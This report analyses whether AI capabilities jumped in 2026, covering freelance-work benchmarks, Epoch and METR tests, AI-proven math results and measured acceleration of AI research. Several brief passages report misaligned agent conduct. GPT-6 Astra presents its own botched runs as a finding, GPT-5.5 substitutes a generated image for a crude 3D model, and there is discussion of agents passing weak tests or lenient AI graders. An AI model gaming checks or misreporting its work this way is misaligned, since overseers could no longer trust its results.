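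Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes November's Mythos 5.2 as moderately more capable than its predecessor, but he rejects Anthropic's reassurances about the pace of its research. He cites METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI research inside Anthropic was moving about 1.9 times as fast as before, which matches the speed-up in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025. A single jump from Mythos Preview would explain part of this speed-up. The index would have risen 13.6 points over the following year on the old trend, and an extra 5.8 points from Mythos Preview would make the year's average pace about 1.4 times the old one. The rest would need another explanation, such as faster progress in Anthropic's unreleased models.

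## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Most of the tests used to compare Mythos Preview with other models have answers that a computer can check. Clients and employers judge work by different standards, but agents have improved quickly by those standards too. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on freelance projects, nearly all of which a person had already completed for pay. The best agent completed 2.5% of these projects acceptably in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. On some other kinds of real work, the best models still fall short of what an employer would accept.

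### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers left out jobs that involve talking to the client, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can clarify a vague request.

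Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Three graders vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement among them. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale, tried to automate it. According to its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the AI grader was tuned to match human graders on older models, which had completed 3.3% of projects. The AI grader then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, while human graders passed them on only 6.3% and 8.3%. The AI grader's results implied a fivefold increase over the older models, but the increase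 measured by human graders was about twofold.

In one of GPT-5.5's bathroom designs, for example, the agent used an image generator to make its realistic picture of the room. The picture was supposed to show the 3D model, but the model was a crude, untextured shape. A grader would have to open the 3D file to find this out.

The table lists the main scores. Those up to Fable 5 come from Scale Labs, and the last three come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The September release dates come from Maier's *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026) and Jozefiak's *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (2026).

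| Model | Date | Projects completed acceptably | Successes per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, best agent at the index's launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.8% | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 6.3% | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 8.3% | 9.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 15.8% | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | early September 2026 | about 21% | 27 |
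| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | about 21% | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 41.3% | 70 |

### Was the last rise a step jump?

Percentage scores can make steady progress look like a jump, so the last column, which shows successes per 100 failures, is a better guide to the trend. That figure grew about tenfold between October 2025 and early September 2026, doubling roughly every three months. It then grew 2.6-fold between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. This took just over two months, compared with just over four at the earlier pace. Fable 5.2 was therefore about two months ahead; on the earlier trend, it would have scored about 30%.

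The trend is too uncertain to confirm a lead that small. The launch score of 2.5% is six projects out of 240, and allowing only for chance, the agent's true rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Fable 5.2's lead would be between one and four months, depending on the true rate.

The rise looks more ordinary when Fable 5.2 is compared with Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series. Successes per 100 failures grew 3.75-fold in the five months between the two models, doubling every 2.6 months, which is only slightly faster than the trend.

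Fable 5 looked more like a jump when it came out. It nearly doubled the score of Opus 4.8, released only 12 days earlier. The gap was also large on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores of 65.5% for Fable 5 and 45.3% for Opus 4.8. Mercor had never recorded a larger gain between successive leading models.

But Opus 4.8 belonged to a cheaper series, and Mythos Preview had already existed for months, so Opus 4.8 was a poor guide to what Anthropic could do. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend.

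Test conditions changed as well. Agents had a budget of $30 per project when the index launched. For the three models added in July, the Center for AI Safety raised this to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because that model costs more to run. It also added a second agent that criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Part of the rise since 2025 probably came from the second agent and the larger budgets.

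The index is therefore strong evidence of fast progress on freelance work, but only weak evidence of a step jump in November.

### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task to a model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

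Some of the mistakes were basic. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra capped their output length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too cluttered to be useful, even though it had received many examples of Epoch AI's house style.

An agent that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. For example, models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

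*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on those two models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

Epoch AI's results conflict with the freelance scores less than they seem to. If GPT-6 Astra had a 21% chance of success on each of the 11 tasks, as it does on a freelance project, it would fail all of them about 7% of the time. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, the models will keep failing most of the remaining tasks, however much they improve.

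### Tasks that need judgement

METR has looked for similar weaknesses in AI research by asking models to design new evaluations of AI and having its own researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can apparently clear the bar narrowly without being useful.

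The models improved over that year, but these ratings can't show whether the improvement was sudden. Nobody knows how much better a model has to get to move up one verbal grade, so the change can't be converted into months ahead of trend. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. METR (2026) lists such a task, based on a collection of rated conceptual arguments, among its tests of Opus 5.5. No program can check whether a philosophical argument is good, so the models have to be compared with human judges.

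On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. GPT-6 Astra made much the same kind of mistake in its failed experiment at Epoch AI. In both cases the model could do the technical work but misjudged what was important.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

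These are large gains in seven months, but performance is still well below what one would expect from METR's tests. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of about three hours or slightly less. METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a model released eight months earlier. The comparison is rough because the models come from different developers and the human times come from different methods. But Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to complete and to check.

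Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the lower rate as a weakness in core software engineering.

Length mattered less than the half-life model predicts. Agents completed 46% of tasks in the shorter group. For tasks twice as long, the model predicts about 21%, but they completed 35%. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects didn't fall with length at all. Current models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours.

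A longer time horizon is therefore a poor guide to which real jobs agents will be able to do next. For mixed work like this, one missing skill may matter more than the number of steps.

### Why test scores run ahead

Epoch AI's caution about work that is hard to check applies to choosing a research direction. Developers can't easily reward a model for choosing well, because success may take a long time to confirm.

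When results are easy to measure, a better model can also help people a great deal. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The study covered a single task, and participants could tell from the running time whether a change had helped.

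Automatic tests also miss much of what makes work good. One freelance project asks for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the small claws holding the stone were crude. A program could easily check that the file opens, but it would have trouble detecting flaws that would make a jeweller unhappy. In Scale Labs' analysis of early failures, 45.6% involved poor quality, often at the level of an amateur or a child, while 17.6% involved corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files.

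Even in software, where automatic tests are most useful, passing them can be poor evidence that an agent can do the work. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that many reported successes on SWE-bench reflect weak tests or leaked answers rather than real fixes.

Employers also need consistently reliable results. An agent with a 90% chance of preparing a monthly report correctly would get all twelve right in only 28% of years. If it always fails on the same kind of report, a manager can learn to give those to a person, but if it fails at random, someone has to check every report.

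METR's repeated runs suggest that most failures are predictable, though GPT-5 was inconsistent on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. Those are probably the tasks a firm would consider handing over next, so inconsistency would do the most harm there.

### How use can jump when capability doesn't

AI could write most of a company's code even if most code changes still needed a person's involvement. In a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The same month, Decrypt reported Google DeepMind's finding that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic was counting how much of the code AI wrote, while Google DeepMind was counting how often a person had to be involved.

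OpenAI's announcements differ in a similar way. In September, it said it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November figures, which count only tasks finished without human help, are much less impressive.

A simple calculation shows how AI can do most of the writing long before people stop supervising it. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to make a chart, or 15 minutes to check one made by an agent. If the agent's chart is wrong, she makes it herself. If the agent's success rate is p, each chart takes her an average of

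15 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes

This is less than 60 minutes when p is above 25%. A fairly ordinary improvement from 20% to 30% therefore turns an agent from a waste of time into one worth using for every chart.

Now suppose that the check catches every mistake, and that a mistake nobody catches costs 20 hours to put right. Skipping the check saves time only if

1,200 × (1 − p) < 15 + 60 × (1 − p)

which requires p to be above 98.7%. On the half-life model, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, it would take about two years for the agent to go from 25% to 98.7%. Throughout that time, the agent would make nearly all the charts and the analyst would check them.

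Epoch AI's removed chart task is a real example of this. Once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart, Epoch AI partly automated that step in its daily work. Jozefiak describes a similar experience with Opus 4.6, which he used to build an agent that works while he sleeps. He writes that "a whole category of things I had written off became possible". METR estimates that Opus 4.6 was only about three months ahead of trend, and possibly on trend.

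Cost can also decide when an agent becomes worth using. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every freelance project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, because most attempts failed. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would give a cost of about $363. The average price for human work was $633, so the agent would go from more expensive than a person to cheaper, before counting the time needed to find the bad results. Cheaper models would lower the cost further, and Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor. Still, Udinmwen reports that the bills for some researchers' coding agents reach $23,000 a day.

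### How a real jump can go unnoticed

A real jump in capability may take months to have its full effect on how much work gets done, because people still have to review the work. Suppose a software team can review 20 changes a day, and its agent produces 15 good ones. A new model raises the agent's output to 60. The team can still finish only 20, so another 40 changes pile up every day. If the team automates most of its reviewing six months later, it can finish 60 a day, three times as many, with no improvement in the model.

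Permissions and old computer systems can cause similar delays. An agent that can close a firm's monthly accounts is of little use until the firm lets it see the bank records. A hospital may have to replace its records system before an agent can read patients' files. If many organisations are waiting for the same thing, such as an insurer's agreement to cover unsupervised agents, they may all start using agents within weeks of each other, long after the models became good enough.

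## Is workflow execution the likeliest capability to jump?

Slow adoption can hide a jump in AI capability in any kind of work, but jumps are more likely in some kinds than in others. The mechanisms and test results so far suggest five criteria for identifying them. Workflow execution meets most of the criteria, but so do mathematics and computer security, and the evidence of a recent jump is better in security.

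### Five criteria

1. Success needs many steps to go right together. A small cut in the error rate then greatly increases the number of jobs an agent completes.
2. A computer can check the results. Developers can then reward correct work automatically during training, and an agent can use the same checks to find and repair its own mistakes.
3. Current success lies in the middle range, roughly between 20% and 80%. On the S-shaped curves used for benchmarks, scores rise fastest there.
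4. A software update can deliver the gain. Developers can change a harness overnight, while a new model takes much longer to train.
5. Using the new ability requires no new physical equipment. A firm can start using a better accounting agent the day it comes out, but a warehouse has to order robots and install them.

The criteria describe where a small improvement would have a large effect, but a capability that meets all five may still improve at its usual pace. Software delivery and equipment mainly affect how soon a gain reaches users, so a capability can fail those two criteria and still jump. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, produced the largest gain in the controlled tests, though its full effect required new training.

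Automatic checking has the most evidence behind it. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can grade the answers.

### How workflows fare

Among workflows, software repair fits the criteria best. An agent fixing an online shop's checkout page has to reproduce the fault, find its cause, change several files and keep the rest of the shop working. Automatic tests can show within minutes whether the fix works, and the shop can install it the same day. OpenAI's agents finish between a third and a half of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to eight hours, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

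Office work is harder to check than software. If an agent writes a report from forty documents, a program can confirm that the file opens and the totals add up, but it can't easily detect that the agent left out a finding that would have changed the reader's decision. Office work meets the other criteria about as well as software does. The best agent completed 41% of freelance projects acceptably.

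Better AI graders could close this gap by letting developers train agents on office work as they do on code. But the graders are still too generous. On the same freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety's AI grader passed GPT-5.5's work nearly three times as often as people did. An agent trained with such a grader might learn to produce work that only looks finished.

### Mathematics: a jump or a threshold?

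Mathematics meets the checking criterion better than any other candidate. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, so a developer can reward a model for correct proofs without paying anyone to read them. This also works for proofs in theoretical computer science, which studies how fast computers can solve problems in principle. AI produced a series of notable results in both fields in 2026.

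| Date | Result | Developer of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart | OpenAI |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | OpenAI |
| October | 706 significant results, released at once | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about the hardness of logic problems | OpenAI, with a separate refutation from Anthropic |
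| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | Anthropic |
| 2 December | Counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces | Anthropic |

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the unit distance result as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Six months later, AI had helped solve the most famous problem in mathematics.

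The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about how long a computer needs to find out whether any combination of true-or-false values makes a logical formula true. Trying every combination for a formula with n variables takes up to 2^n attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Cook (2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that the time needed in the worst case is exponential.

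The refutation removed the basis for many theoretical results, but it won't speed up any real program. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the Riemann proof with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. His attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics.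 It Will Change Everything*, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the Lean version within a day by running several proof-checking programs, without having to understand the proof.

The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Roughly, the question is whether a well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in December that an internal Anthropic model had found a five-page counterexample. The difficulty can't have been the length of the written argument, so mathematical progress doesn't depend only on making fewer mistakes over many steps.

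The pace of these results surprised forecasters. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. A jump in ability would explain the surprise, but steady progress could have produced it too, because a problem remains open until someone has a complete proof.

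An invented example shows how sharp the change can be. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a developer runs 20,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 18%

If a better model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, the chance of getting at least one correct proof rises to 86%. But the developer could get the same 86% from the old model by paying for ten times as many attempts, and Lean would identify the correct proof in either case. A developer who can afford enough attempts therefore doesn't need a success rate in the middle range for mathematics, whereas a payroll agent has to get payroll right every month.

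The timing of the results also suggests that several developers were crossing the same threshold. Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm behind its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already working on a rival Navier–Stokes proof when OpenAI released its solution, and in November they announced a stronger one. Even people working without AI may have been close. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI help, and mathematicians are still checking it.

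Publication can also bunch results together. OpenAI released its 706 results at once, but its models may have found them over a longer period.

A threshold crossing is therefore the better-supported explanation. Models may also have jumped in ability, but we can't tell from the dates of famous proofs, which also depend on how much developers spend, which problems they choose and when they publish. The proofs also don't imply that models are about to get better at office work. Williams suggests that the ability behind the proofs may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

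### Security, judgement, persuasion and driving

Computer security meets all five criteria. An attacker breaking into a company's network has to find a way in, steal a password, move to another machine and avoid raising an alarm, and one mistake can end the attempt. The result is easy to check because the agent either reads the protected file or doesn't. Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's harder simulated network in three of ten attempts, so there was room for rapid improvement. A better attacking agent can also spread as software and run on ordinary computers.

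Judgement is the hardest capability to check. A manager who closes a shop on an agent's advice may need a year to learn whether the advice was good, and she will never see what would have happened otherwise. Even in software, automatic tests don't cover all the judgement involved. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written fixes that passed the tests.

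Training on such tests could therefore produce a misleading jump. If agents went from passing 60% of tests to passing 90%, and maintainers still accepted only half of the passing fixes, usable fixes would rise from 30% to 45%. A real jump in judgement would matter more than most other improvements, because poor judgement holds agents back in many jobs.

Persuasion can be partly checked. An advertiser learns within hours how many people clicked on an advertisement, but finding out whether it changed anyone's vote takes much longer. Persuading someone can take one message or a long conversation, so compounding matters only in some cases. In November 2026, Nieman Lab reported a count that put spending on promoting AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections at $187 million, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That is a jump in use, but it doesn't show that the advertisements persuaded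 anyone.

Autonomous driving needs vehicles, which take time to build, and experienced systems already succeed on nearly every trip. The driverless taxi company Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Regulators can still close a whole class of roads to these cars because of rare failures. Fortune reported in November that California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Once Waymo fixes the problem and satisfies regulators, freeway service could return suddenly, even if the cars' average driving has barely changed.

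### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI research is also a workflow. An agent working on a new training method writes code, runs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. Unlike better bookkeeping, better AI research speeds up work on later models, so it could make later gains in other capabilities larger.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

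The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold rise in the pace of Anthropic's index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. Because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, readers can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

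Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration is therefore strongest where results can be checked automatically, and its effect on broader work is less certain.

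### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has.

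An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with a true figure above or below two, so much depends on how the company describes the result. Its public risk report in August said AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

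METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but says those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive, because progress doesn't depend on their labour alone. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up their labour roughly tenfold.

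She begins with what determines a model's capability:

effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute

A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gets more out of the same computing power. With a multiplier of two, one training run achieves as much as a run twice the size did under the old method. Suppose that better methods and larger training runs each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the pace doubles from two units a year to four and larger runs still contribute one, better methods must contribute three, three times as many as before. If methods had supplied two thirds of the old progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the pace.

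Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 as a reasonable range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

New methods in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and combine in a simple way that economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

pace of new methods ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

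If computing power for experiments stays fixed, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up, so doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In a year at double the pace, researchers use up two years' worth of the easier discoveries, but the company has had only one year to hire people and add computers. AI has to make up for the missing year of growth. If that growth would have been equivalent to 60% more labour, for example, a 6.25-fold requirement would rise to tenfold. She is very uncertain about the tenfold figure and says that much more or less is plausible.

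Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up in this sense to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, doing everything from reading to typing ten times faster. This is a larger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, because they would have to divide up the work and wait for one another.

The result depends heavily on the overall speed-up she starts from, so the table repeats her calculation for several values, without the allowance for harder ideas. The first figure in each range assumes that methods supplied two thirds of the old progress, and the second assumes they supplied half.

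| Overall speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up in new methods | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end for METR | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 | Part due to AI | 2.05 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | METR's main estimate | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | High end for METR | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated the 1.7 figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This figure is more relevant than the full doubling to how much AI helps researchers, because it counts only AI's contribution. It still surprised them. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had given a less than 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

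The assumption about experiments may matter even more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI helps researchers produce more ideas, their employer has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. He uses a similar formula with slightly different weights:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

For new methods to arrive 2.5 times as fast with no extra research compute, labour must speed up about 5.3-fold. If research compute has grown to twice the level the old trend predicted, a threefold speed-up is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once he counts the extra computing power. METR is confident about training compute, but that doesn't resolve this objection, because a company can expand its experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. However,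 Tadepalli infers the expansion from Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than purchase records would be.

### What staff reports and code output add

Cotra finds her tenfold figure surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their speed-up at about twelvefold. Such reports are weak support. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted from its own earlier research that answers to such surveys are often poorly calibrated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post written soon after Mythos Preview appeared, called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

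Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His argument holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, a lower bound of twofold is far too low to confirm a tenfold speed-up.

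### Will progress keep accelerating?

Other developers may not have sped up as much. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capabilities index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

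In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. His statement is hard to reconcile with the October report unless AI's contribution grew quickly in the autumn or he was counting help that hadn't changed the overall pace. The report deserves more weight because it drew on measurements. But both the report and METR's assessment relied on a company's private data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has pulled ahead.

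Even a real doubling doesn't necessarily lead to another. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the feedback loop into stages. A more capable model provides more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces a more capable model. Progress keeps accelerating only if the whole loop is strong enough.

If one extra month of progress helped researchers gain another 0.8 months, which led to a further 0.64 months, and so on, the gains would shrink each round and add up to five months, including the first. If each month instead led to 1.2 more, every round would be larger than the one before, and progress would keep speeding up until something else limited it.

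Davidson thinks METR's findings considerably strengthen the case for the first stage, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have provided a lot of extra labour. The second stage is less certain. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computers. But experiments might still become a bottleneck if progress reached several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones.

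Davidson concludes that continued acceleration has become more likely but "could still go either way". In an earlier version of the essay, he estimated that full automation of AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without a self-sustaining loop.

A faster pace would also make individual releases look more like jumps. Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months and the pace of progress doubles. Each release would then contain six months of progress on the old trend, so each model would be three months further ahead of that trend than the one before. These apparent jumps would disappear once analysts fitted a new trend, unless the pace rose again.

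### How the candidates compare

The table rates each candidate on the five criteria, along with the evidence that it has recently made a step jump.

| Candidate | Many steps | Automatic checking | Success in the middle range | Software update can deliver it | No new equipment | Evidence of a recent jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software workflows | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
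| Office workflows | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Often | Yes | Not required | Partly | Yes | Weak for a jump, strong for a threshold crossing |
| Computer security | Yes | Yes, for exploiting flaws | Yes, on hard tests | Yes | Yes | Moderate, and the best of the group |
| AI research | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly, since experiments need chips | Weak for a jump, moderate for a change of pace |
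| Judgement without quick feedback | Sometimes | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Weak |
| Persuasion | Sometimes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Weak for ability, strong for use |
| Driving | Yes | Partly | No, already high | Yes | No | Weak |

Workflow execution is a weaker candidate than security for two reasons. Mythos Preview's estimated lead over the field was seven months in security, but about three months in software repair and none in operating a computer by looking at the screen. Security tasks also have clearer results than most office work, which makes them easier to train on. Mathematics is similarly easy to check, and its recent results are far more striking, even if they came from steady improvement.

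Workflow execution is a broad category. Different jobs require different skills that AI still lacks, so a sudden improvement is much more likely in one kind of workflow than in all of them at once.

However, a general improvement in workflow execution would matter more because it would affect many kinds of work. Breaking into a network and running an AI experiment are both workflows, so if agents became much better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes, they would improve at those as well as at bookkeeping and software repair. A jump is most likely in work that combines many steps with quick, automatic checks, which includes software repair and security but excludes much office work.

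## Can a jump be seen coming?

Forecasters can often tell roughly when steady progress will cross a threshold, but their methods give little warning of a sudden jump. Some of the best-informed people in the field overestimated progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden advances in 38 technological trends, such as ship size and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years ahead of trend it is, much like the measure of months ahead of trend. In one of its examples, a technology that had been improving by two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new version reaches 800. That gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the jump is 95 years.

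The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. These figures overstate how often technologies jump, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even in these trends, only about 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps.

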